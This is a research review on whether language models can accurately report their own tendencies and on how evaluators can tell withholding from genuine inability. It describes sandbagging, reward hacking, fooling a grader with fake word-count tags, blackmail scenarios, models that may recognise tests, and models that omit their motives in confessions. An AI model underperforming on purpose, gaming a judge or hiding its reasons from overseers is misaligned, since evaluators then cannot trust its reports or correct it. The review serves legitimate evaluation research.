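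A model might also predict its own behavior better than another model does only because the two are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this trend would predict. These models had not been trained to predict themselves, so the result does not contradict Binder and colleagues', but it shows that when a model predicts itself better than a dissimilar model does, that is weak evidence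 of introspection.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter definition. A process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that uses no more computation. Someone who reports a fever after reading a thermometer is right about their own body, but isn't introspecting by this definition, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

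They illustrated this with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. Four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. These models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were. Temperature is an unusually hard test, though, because the software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model can only infer it from the words chosen.

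A later training study by Zeng and colleagues gives the sceptics some support. They trained models from three open families to answer questions about their own behaviour. The models improved, but comparisons across models gave no consistent sign that the improvement came from privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to predict whether editing a prompt would change their behaviour. The skill carried over to prompts from new sources, but the researchers do not claim that it comes from introspection or privileged access.

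*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Outside models predicted a model's behaviour better when given its own explanations of its answers than when given explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which have no separate reasoning trace to draw on. Some of the advantage may again be due to similarity, since the rival explanations came from different families.

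### What the controls found

Blandfort and Pawar ran nine evaluations, covering exam accuracy, demographic bias, sycophancy, reward hacking, tool misuse, lying under pressure, blackmail and similar scenarios, and two aspects of how models behave as airline agents. They tested 12 entries from six developers: six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning. They wrote down their main claims before scoring the final results.

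| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's own past rates, shown to the model | +0.19 |
| The same past rates, shown to Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
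| Exact test items, other models asked about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Seeing the exact items helped. Asking the model about itself worked about as well as asking the generic question, since the small difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be chance. Other models' answers about themselves did better than the answers to either question. In the best-fit comparison, which left out models that gave the same answer throughout, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models, a self-advantage of only +0.02.

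A model asked about AI agents in general might imagine itself as the agent and so still draw on self-knowledge. This is unlikely to matter much with the best-fit comparison, because such answers would also fit the model's own behaviour best.

Measurement error lowers all these correlations. The exam test used 20 questions per subject, and a model that would get 70% right in the long run can easily score from 50% to 90% on 20 questions. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation with the measured rates that a predictor could expect if it knew the true rates. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it by simulating 300 pairs of repeat measurements for each model and evaluation, averaging the correlation within pairs, and taking the square root. If repeats correlate at 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8. They dropped cases in which repeats correlated below 0.5. When the models could see the exact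 items, their self-predictions typically reached only 27% of the ceiling, so noise does not explain the poor results.

The models might also have been so alike that little was specific to any one of them. One check is to estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as 1 − (r/c)², where c is the ceiling and r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates. For example, if r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the share is 44%. The share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, so a poor score for self-knowledge means little there, but it was 76% for demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole. On demographic bias, predictions from a description correlated at −0.11 with the model's behaviour. When the exact items were shown, the personal and generic questions both scored +0.26.

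The models may have had a little self-knowledge. After the researchers allowed for what other models' behaviour could predict, the item-informed self-predictions still added a little information (a partial correlation of +0.12), mainly about demographic bias and sycophancy. That information might instead have come from general clues in the items that the other models' behaviour did not reflect. A self-advantage can also easily appear by chance. An earlier round of the study found advantages of +0.21 for tool misuse and +0.17 for exam accuracy, but these became −0.11 and +0.03 in the final test.

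Frontier models did not predict their own behavior detectably better than smaller models did. Their self-reports scored 0.02 higher on the four evaluations used for this comparison, but the uncertainty range was 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### Teaching a model about itself

Developers might be able to train self-knowledge into models that lack it. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of how often they had answered "yes" to various kinds of question. They then asked the models to predict, for 40 new categories, how much their answers depended on whether "yes" or "no" affirmed a behaviour. For Qwen2.5-72B, the correlation between predictions and behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.85. But the training had also changed the model's behaviour, and its predictions correlated more strongly with its behaviour before the training, at 0.95.

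Gemma-4-31B's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.41 after this training. Other models' behaviour also became a better predictor of Gemma's, by 0.12, which means that training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting that 0.12 leaves a gain of 0.29 that seems specific to Gemma. The improvement did not spread consistently to exam accuracy or sycophancy.

The researchers also repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting features of a single reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the score for its self-reports about how often it does things rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. The researchers suggest that a model computes a single reply in one pass, so training only has to connect that information to words, whereas no single pass contains a rate across many situations. This hypothesis may not hold for every general tendency. Singh and colleagues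 describe a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, which finetuned models to give different features randomly generated weights when classifying things and found that the models reported those weights accurately.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the mechanism

Konrad argues in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) that even if a model passed all of these controls, its accuracy would not show how it produced its reports. If a model's internal state is never varied independently of the prompt, a mechanism that uses only the prompt could produce the same reports as one that consults the state. Researchers therefore have to vary the state and the prompt separately and check which one changes the reports.

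Konrad tried a version of this on three small open models, using steering vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm. The models had to say how they would answer a question if researchers steered them towards one emotion. Without examples, their reports shared slightly more words with the correct emotion's answers. When the models first saw four example answers produced under a different emotion, all three models' reports shifted slightly towards that emotion's answers, by at most about 14% of the distance between the two sets of answers.

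This is good evidence that a prompt can change what a model says about itself, but weak evidence that models ignore their internal states. The researchers did not steer the models during the reports, so the models had no such emotion to report on and had to describe its effects hypothetically. Concept injection tests access better because the state is present when the model reports on it.

### What a generic answer means for a diagnosis

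A model that falsely says "I would not do that" may be relying on a general picture of AI assistants rather than withholding what it knows. Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a maths problem, which changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When asked whether the addition would change their answer, both models answered no, although they had no obvious reason to lie.

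Models could get this general picture from the many descriptions of AI assistants in their training data, and post-training may reinforce it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions barely tracked how human raters judged their behaviour, and suggests that post-training teaches a coherent "helpful assistant" self-presentation without making behaviour match it. A model that has learned only the self-presentation fails the access condition, so its false denial is an inability to report rather than withholding.

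Before treating a false denial as a lie, an evaluator should put the same question to several other models and ask the original model about AI agents in general. If all the answers are similar, the denial is poor evidence that the model was lying. The model could still be lying, because the safest way to hide a tendency would be to give the same answer as other models. Models also give more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general, so a model may be withholding some of the information it has.

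Blandfort and Pawar's results apply when an evaluator asks how a model would behave in situations it has not yet faced, so they do not excuse a false "I did not do that" from a model that can still reread what it did.

The results are also limited because the frontier models used little or no reasoning and some evaluations had as few as seven conditions per model. In the longer agent tasks, the models saw only the opening of each task, so they may have failed to foresee how the task would unfold rather than how they would respond to it.

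A more serious problem is that a model may notice it is being tested and behave better than usual. The measured rate would then be the wrong standard for judging its self-report. A model that said it would sometimes blackmail someone would be counted as inaccurate, even if that was true outside tests. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in 20 runs of each of the 24 scenarios, which involved blackmail, leaking and similar acts. Blandfort and Pawar had to exclude those results because there was no variation to predict, and they could not determine from their controls whether the models were well behaved or had recognised the test.

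## Forced-choice tests for avoidance, ignorance and failed recall

Clinicians had to tell withholding from inability long before AI researchers did. According to *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018), about 20% to 30% of people who commit violent crimes claim not to remember them. Such a claim can help the offender, for instance by making a killing look unplanned. Forensic psychologists sometimes check it with symptom validity testing, in which the suspect answers a series of questions about the crime by choosing between the correct answer and an equally plausible wrong one. Someone who remembers nothing can only guess, and will get about half right. Someone who gets far fewer than half right must be recognising the correct answers and avoiding them.

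The binomial distribution shows how low a score must be to suggest avoidance rather than guessing. If a person guesses on n two-option questions, the probability of getting exactly k right is C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of n. The probability of getting k or fewer right is the sum of these probabilities for every score from 0 to k. On 50 questions, a guesser averages 25 correct. A score of 17 is good evidence of avoidance, because a guesser would score 17 or lower only about 1.6% of the time. A score of 22 is very weak evidence, because a guesser would score 22 or lower about 24% of the time.

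Jelicic describes Randy, who said he had no memory of stabbing his girlfriend. Investigators wrote 25 questions from a forensic reconstruction that neither he nor his lawyer had seen. Ten psychologists then picked the likelier answer to each question, and the examiners dropped five questions because one option looked more plausible than the other. Randy got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong. Someone guessing would get 14 or more wrong just under 6% of the time, and Jelicic concludes that the chance the amnesia was genuine was less than 6%.

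That doesn't follow, because the chance also depends on how many people fake amnesia. Suppose 80 out of 100 suspects who claim amnesia really have it. About five of the 80 would do as badly as Randy by chance. If half of the 20 fakers also did, about a third of the low scorers would have real amnesia. The case against Randy was stronger than his score alone, since he had taken no alcohol or drugs that could explain the memory loss and had scored high on a questionnaire for feigned symptoms. An evaluator testing a model would also need such supporting evidence.

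### Why few people score below chance

The test catches only people who give too many wrong answers. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies it detects 40% to 60% of people who are pretending and correctly clears about 95% of those who are not. About 40% of pretenders choose wrong answers on purpose. Another 45% to 50% suspect that the examiner is looking for this, so they mix right and wrong answers to get about half right.

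Below-chance scores can be even rarer in practice. *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"* (Erdodi, 2023) reports that none of 470 patients scored below chance on either of two forced-choice memory tests, although some had failed several other checks. One was the Test of Memory Malingering, in which people look at 50 drawings and then pick each one out of a pair. Patients with real memory disorders do well on it, so clinicians become suspicious of any score below 45, a threshold far above chance. Evaluators of language models can't set a threshold like this for self-reports, because they have no group of models known to be unable to report their reasons.

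The test also works better when it looks hard. Among 1,032 people with claimed injuries or chronic pain, below-chance scores were more common on the sections that seemed more difficult (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009, *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*). *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* warns that people who notice the task is easy may realise what it is for and answer normally. A model that recognises an evaluation could do the same.

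People who mix right and wrong answers to look like they are guessing sometimes alternate too much. They switch between right and wrong about 60% of the time, whereas a guesser switches about 50%. Orthey and colleagues asked students to fake red-green colour blindness over 100 trials and compared them with simulated guessers. The number of switches distinguished the two groups moderately well, scoring 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This check is unlikely to help with a model that answers each question in a separate conversation, because the model cannot see its previous answers.

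### Telling models to underperform

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) reported a pilot study of whether small language models score below chance when they are trying to do badly. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini each answered 500 exam questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four sets of instructions, for 24,000 answers in all. Every question had ten options, so a guesser would get 10% right, and the models had to reply with a single letter.

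One set of instructions was to "deliberately underperform" and answer like a much weaker model. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as under the honest instructions on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject.

Llama did follow the instruction to underperform, and its economics score fell from 49.2% to 30.0%. But it seems to have done so mainly by favouring letters in the middle of the list, with E making up 31.8% of its answers and F 26.1%. As a result, the instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions where E was correct.

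When Cacioli gave the models a more specific instruction, to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy in economics dropped to 0.024, or four correct answers on about 167 questions. Guessing would give about 17, and a guesser would do as badly as Qwen only about once in 7,000 attempts. Phi scored 0.030 in both psychology and economics. So these two models could identify many of the right answers well enough to avoid them, but telling them to "underperform" did not make them do so. Qwen still scored 0.120 on law, however, and Llama did not fall below chance in any subject under any instruction.

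The pilot may also have missed some avoidance, because a model can only avoid answers it knows. Llama scored 26.4% on law when it was trying, which is what it would get if it knew about 18% of the answers and guessed the rest. If it had avoided every answer it knew and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 8%, which is too high to count as below chance because the study needed a score of about 6%.

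Llama's preference for E and F might have come from the way the questions listed their options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating each list by a random number of places, so that every option moved to a different letter. When trying to underperform, Llama chose E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% with the rotated one. With the rotated order, Llama answered correctly 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when that answer was at A.

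The result was less clear for individual questions. Cacioli had predicted that Llama would choose the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%, so the study counts this test as ambiguous. The content of the options evidently still influenced Llama. When E was correct, Llama chose it 72.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had chosen by letter alone. Llama was therefore more likely to choose E when it was correct, whereas avoidance would have made it less likely to do so.

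Cacioli suggests that evaluators look for a sudden preference for certain answer positions. This check takes little effort, needs only the model's answers, and would have caught Llama. But the evidence comes from one small model following an explicit instruction, and nobody knows how often other pressures would produce the same pattern in an honest model. The check would also miss a model that chose plausible wrong answers spread evenly across the letters. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing games, models trained to underperform imitated weaker models convincingly. A score at or above chance is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't hiding what it knows.

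### Words a model recognises but cannot produce

A forced choice can also show that a model has information it failed to give when asked an open question. The model may not be withholding that information, since people often recognise things they cannot recall. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966), people learned lists of words from named categories. They recalled more words when they could see the category names during recall, so they had stored words they could not produce unaided. Such words are available (stored in memory) but not accessible (retrievable with the cues at hand). Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name that we cannot recall but would recognise in a list.

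"Accessible" here means something narrower than the kind of access that matters for self-reports. If a person recalls a word only after hearing its category, the word was not accessible before that, but the person did have access to it in the broader sense.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, looked for the same gap in six open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The models read a definition and had to name the word. The researchers counted a word as a failure only if the model gave no acceptable answer in 21 attempts. Depending on the model, this happened for 15% to 29% of 1,503 English words and 57% to 72% of 903 Chinese ones. The researchers then offered four options, in four different orders. They counted a word as recognised if the model was right in at least three of the orders, and as unrecognised if it was right in at most one. Among the failures,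 recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

For example, when Qwen2.5-72B was given a definition of "unilateralism", it answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but it picked "unilateralism" from the list in each of the four orders tested. When the researchers told it that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts.

Recognition alone doesn't prove that the model knew the word, because it could work out which option best fits the definition. When Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word with a wrong one that roughly fitted, models consistently chose the wrong word in 28% to 41% of cases. The first-letter hint is a better test, since it gives the model no options to compare. The researchers gave each model another 20 attempts at every word it had failed to produce, with or without a hint.

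| Hint | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct letter raised production by 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. The no-hint comparison accounts for words the model produces simply by trying again, and the wrong-letter comparison shows that not just any hint helps. The increase was also about 50 points for English words that human annotators confirmed were the only good answer to their definitions, so the letter was not just helping the model choose between several correct words.

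Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have searched their vocabulary for a word that fitted both the definition and the letter, rather than retrieving a stored answer. The English results provide some evidence against this, since the hint produced the right word more often than a wrong word that fitted the definition equally well. But that comparison used only 44 definitions, and the Chinese results showed no clear difference.

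These models had no obvious reason to conceal a word like "unilateralism". So if a model fails an open question and then chooses the right answer from a list, evaluators shouldn't conclude that it was withholding the answer. They should also let a model reason before they decide that it cannot answer. Asking the models to think step by step, with no hint, raised production of the English words by 31 points compared with retrying the same number of times.

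The models' own reports did not help to distinguish the two kinds of failure. Xia and colleagues told the models to reply "TOT" (tip of the tongue) if they felt they knew the word but could not retrieve it, and "DK" if they did not know it. If these reports were informative, the models should have said "TOT" more often about words they later recognised. The odds of a "TOT" report were only 1.06 times as high for those words as for the others, where 1 would mean no difference. The uncertainty range is 0.75 to 1.50, so the reports might still carry a little information.

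How often a model reported having a word on the tip of its tongue depended mainly on the model. In a larger comparison of 14 models, Gemma-3-27B reported this for four of the 1,503 English words and Mistral-7B for 1,468.

Failing to recognise something does not prove ignorance either. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 people learned 48 pairs of words until they had recalled them perfectly twice. They then failed to recognise about 10% of the second words when tested. The first word of each pair had been a better cue for the second than the second word itself.

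### Offering a model a choice of reasons

An evaluator could turn "Why did you do that?" into a forced choice by listing several candidate reasons, including the real one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly asked a model to pick an injected concept from a list of nine. Reasons are harder to test because some sound much better than others.

A below-chance score is evidence of avoidance only if a respondent with no access would find the options equally attractive. If Nisbett and Wilson had asked shoppers in the stockings experiment to choose between "its position in the row" and "the quality of the knit", nearly all of them would probably have chosen quality. They would have scored far below chance without knowing that position had influenced them.

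Randy's examiners used a panel to check this. An evaluator could likewise ask other models which reason sounds most likely, without telling them what caused the decision. But it may be impossible to make "the applicant's nationality" sound as likely as "the applicant's experience".

A better solution is to assign the true reason at random. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model to choose products for 100 fictitious characters, with random weights for features such as price and noise. An evaluator could ask the model, for each character, whether price or noise had more influence on its choices. Each answer would be right about half the time, so a model with no access to its reasons would get about 50 out of 100 even if it always found price more plausible. Guessing would produce a score of 38 or lower only about 1% of the time.

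When one reason is embarrassing, the evaluator can compare how often the model chooses it when it is true and when it is false. Suppose a model picks nationality in 2% of the decisions that nationality influenced and in 2% of the decisions it didn't. The model may dislike that option whether or not it is true, so this isn't evidence that it has access to its reasons. If the figures were 2% and 20%, the model would be avoiding nationality specifically when it was the real reason, which requires some information about the cause. If the model never picked nationality, the evaluator could not tell avoidance from ignorance.

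An evaluator can question a model thousands of times, which would be impossible with a suspect, but the binomial calculation needs separate decisions, each with its own randomly assigned cause. If the evaluator asks about one decision 50 times, a model that finds one wrong reason convincing may choose it every time. Having many options also makes a low score less informative. With ten options and only 20 questions, a guesser would get every question wrong about 12% of the time, so even a score of zero would prove little.

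High scores also need checking, because Jelicic warns that suspects can learn details of a crime from the media, the police or their lawyer, and then answer correctly without remembering anything. A model might similarly work out the reason from the prompt or its own answer, so the evaluator should check whether another model given the same text scores just as well. Some questions should also leave out the true reason and offer "none of these" as an option, so the evaluator can measure how often the model accepts a plausible but wrong reason.

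If the model fails an open question, the evaluator could try a partial hint before offering a list, such as saying that something about the layout of the question had influenced the answer. They would need to compare this with asking again without a hint and with giving a wrong hint, as Xia and colleagues did. The wrong hint is essential because models often agree with suggestions, as when the models Mehta tested reported hints that were not there. Partial hints may also fail to bring out a model's reasons. When Xia and colleagues tested facts such as capital cities, chemical elements and products of two numbers, the equivalent hint brought out only 2% of the answers that models had recognised but not produced, compared with 63% for English words.

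The evaluator should ask about a decision in the same conversation in which the model made it. Xia and colleagues found that when they asked about a word's first letter in a new conversation, models often answered about a different word. One model could correctly produce "adventure" but gave the word's first letter as "E", apparently because it had switched to "escapade". A model asked about an earlier decision in a new conversation might likewise explain the decision it would make now.

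Even a well-designed test could not tell strategic withholding from trained non-disclosure, since either could produce a score far below chance. Clinicians have a similar problem. Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (2021), in the *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment*, regard a score significantly below chance as a sign that the person deliberately avoided the right answer. But they take it to support a verdict of malingering (faking or exaggerating an impairment for external benefit) only if the person has something to gain.

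## Changing what the model stands to lose by disclosing

An evaluator can ask a model the same question many times while changing what the model stands to lose by answering truthfully. If the model gives the real reason more often when it has less to lose, that suggests withholding, because a model with no access to the reason would have nothing more to disclose. Clinicians can ask whether a patient has something to gain from a false answer, but they can rarely remove that incentive and ask again.

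If a model discloses its reasons equally often regardless of what it stands to lose, that is only weak evidence that it cannot report them. The rate would also stay the same if the model were following a trained habit, or if it were withholding its reasons and did not believe the stakes had changed.

Rising disclosure needs a control too, because a model may start confessing to things it never did. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as self-promotion, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 2.5% at most. (One of the four traits was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do, so a few of these confessions may have been true.)

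The evaluator should therefore lower the stakes both for decisions the factor influenced and for those it didn't. If a model's mentions of nationality then rise from 5% to 40% where nationality mattered, but only from 5% to 8% where it didn't, the model had been leaving out information it had. If mentions rise to 40% in both groups, the model has only become more likely to cite nationality, whether or not it mattered.

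### Deniable answers

Survey researchers have long tried to reduce what people risk by answering honestly. In a list experiment, a method introduced in 1984, respondents see several statements and report only how many are true of them. A randomly chosen half get the same list plus one sensitive statement. *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023) describes a version with three ordinary statements. If people who see only those three report an average of 1.5, and people who also see the sensitive one report an average of 1.7, the sensitive statement is true of about 20% of respondents, although nobody has admitted to it.

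A list experiment's estimate is right only if adding the extra statement doesn't change people's other answers and people count that statement truthfully. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) names continued misreporting as one possible reason list experiments go wrong.

Randomised response, an older method, has each person privately flip a coin to decide whether to answer the sensitive question or a harmless one, so a "yes" reveals little about that person. If half of people would say yes to the harmless question and 40% say yes overall, the harmless question accounts for 25 of those 40 points. The other 15 come from the half who answered the sensitive question, so its true rate is 30%. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) used a list experiment instead, partly because people trust the coin less and don't always follow it.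 A language model has no private coin. If it writes down the result of the flip, an overseer may be able to read it, and if it doesn't, nobody can check that it flipped.

In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The basic list had two true statements (such as "Dolphins are mammals") and two false ones (such as "The Earth is flat"). Chupilkin then added sensitive statements that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Each model answered each list 100 times. Claude and Gemini counted all four sensitive statements at least some of the time, while GPT-5 counted only mass surveillance. When Chupilkin asked directly for a yes or no, Claude endorsed none of them, and Gemini and GPT-5 endorsed only mass surveillance.

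Adding "The Sun rises in the West" did not raise the counts, so the models were not just giving higher numbers for longer lists. But a plainly false statement is a weak control for a debatable one, because the models may count any debatable claim as one they agree with. A harmless but debatable statement would have tested this.

The lists also did almost nothing to hide whether a model agreed with the sensitive statement. Anyone can see that two of the four basic statements are true, so a model that answers "three" effectively reveals that it agrees with the sensitive one. A model weighing the consequences would therefore gain little from the format. If the models really were hiding agreement, a trained habit of not endorsing such statements outright explains the results better than strategic concealment does.

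### Raising and lowering the cost of an admission

Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model misbehaved, so they could compare its answers with its behaviour, which Chupilkin could not do. Several of their tests changed how incriminating an honest prediction would be.

The simplest change was to ask models about AI agents in general instead of about themselves. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, but exam accuracy 7 points higher, so they were shifting their answers in whichever direction made them look better. The table compares both kinds of prediction with the models' measured behaviour.

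| Behaviour | Error when asked about itself | Error when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user who is wrong | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| Reward hacking | −0.02 | +0.31 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Lying under pressure | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −0.33 | −0.17 |

A flattering answer can be accurate. The gap between the models' predictions about themselves and about other agents was largest for reward hacking, where their predictions about themselves were almost exactly right on average and their predictions about other agents were far too high. For tool misuse, they greatly underestimated the rate whether the question was about themselves or other agents, so most of that error had nothing to do with protecting themselves.

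Models may also answer the "Would you" question by stating a policy and the question about AI agents by making an estimate. In a follow-up with six smaller models, 72% of the answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar describe replies in which a model writes "I would not" and predicts 0 for itself, then reasons that a typical assistant would defer to a confident user and predicts 100 for that assistant.

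If the models had been hiding what they knew about themselves, the gap between the two answers should have been widest where a model behaved worse than others. But Blandfort and Pawar found no relationship between the gap and how a model's behaviour differed from the average (correlations from −0.03 to +0.05), so the flattering shift looks more like a general tendency than targeted concealment.

They also tried a list experiment on the six smaller models, covering four kinds of behaviour. It used about half of all the calls they made to collect predictions, and the rates it recovered did not correlate with the models' behaviour (+0.00, with an uncertainty range of −0.09 to +0.10). This is consistent with Chupilkin, who measured only how often models endorsed a statement, because a list might raise the number of admissions without making them more accurate.

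Other ways of making an admission easier worked for one model at a time:

- Promising anonymity, or asking in the third person, left the denials intact.
- Randomised response produced a correlation of 0.47 for one model's tendency to give in to users. The information came from how often the model took the deniable way out, and not from franker answers.
- Slang, together with a reassurance that models do this all the time, got Llama 4 Maverick to stop denying that it would misuse tools. Its predictions rose above zero in 9 of 23 situations and correlated at about 0.47 with its behaviour. Other models kept denying it or gave uninformative answers.

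The Llama result is the study's best candidate for withholding, because the model's answers became more informative when the wording made an admission seem normal. But the researchers tried more than a dozen combinations of wording, model and behaviour, and a correlation that large across 23 situations would arise by chance about once in 40 tries. The result recurred when they repeated the questions, but this does not rule out chance, because the behaviour measurements stayed the same. Across all the wordings, prompts that forced more admissions tended to make the predictions less accurate.

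Giving the models more to lose by disclosing had a clearer effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 0.75 from a general description of the situation. When the description spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0.00. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 0.44 to 0.08. The same kind of detail slightly improved predictions of exam accuracy, which involves no misconduct, so extra detail does not make predictions worse in general.

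The drop in admissions fits strategic withholding, since the models admitted less once an admission looked worse. It fits a trained reflex equally well, because post-training teaches models to deny misconduct and the new description made the misconduct easier to recognise. The models may also have misunderstood the first question and thought the task was to choose the option worth the most points.

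Blandfort and Pawar concede that their incentive tests cannot fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting. They have some evidence for ignorance, since models predicted their own behaviour poorly even when they could see the exact test questions, and no change of wording improved the answers across models. But the tests changed only the wording of the question. Admitting more had no consequences for a model, so one that realised this would have had no reason to change its answer.

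### Paying for confessions

Training can change what a model actually loses by disclosing. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating.

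*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and collect a reward. The argument doesn't depend on the confession judge being hard to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. If the model also has a 50% chance of tricking the confession judge, confessing honestly still earns more than lying as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, since the model can point to the line of code where it cheated.

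In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess is higher. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the results, gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination (stating invented facts). The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it failed to confess to about 7% of its hallucinations.

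In 11% of cases, the model also confessed to a hallucination that had not happened. That is about a fifth of the cases in which it had not hallucinated. Rewarding confessions may have made it too ready to confess. The model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the 12 evaluations, and to less than half in the other.

### Whether the missed confessions were confusion

OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. The best support comes from an experiment in which the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words for a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge scored the confessions, so the model could have learned to fool it there too, but the confessions became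 more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

That shows the model will confess when it can easily recognise and prove the fault, but not why confessions fail elsewhere. A confused model and a concealing one can both break a rule and report that they complied. A capable concealer would also prefer the violations that look most like honest mistakes, so an evaluator who reads the failed cases could easily reach the same conclusion about either model.

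If the misses come from confusion, they should be most common where compliance is hard to check, however serious the violation looks, and they should become rarer if the model has to check its work step by step before it confesses. If they come from concealment, they should cluster around serious violations that the judge is unlikely to notice. Fewer misses after a step-by-step check would not prove confusion, though, because asking for the check also warns a concealing model that the overseer may be checking. The reasoning behind the main answer can also help distinguish the two. While writing its sentences, the model noted that the counts "may not be exact", so confusion would have been a poor explanation if it had then reported full compliance.

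One result in the follow-up by Barak and colleagues fits the confusion account badly. In a sandbagging test, the model learned that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It seemed to confess less fully on this test after confession training than before. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the threshold.

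A model that knows it gave wrong answers to stay under a threshold can still complete the confession form without stating that motive, because the form covers only whether the answer met each objective. If the model leaves the motive out, the cause could be the format, a trained habit of describing faults without motives, or a wish to hide the motive. Asking the model directly for its reason, with and without a threat to deployment, would help to distinguish these causes.

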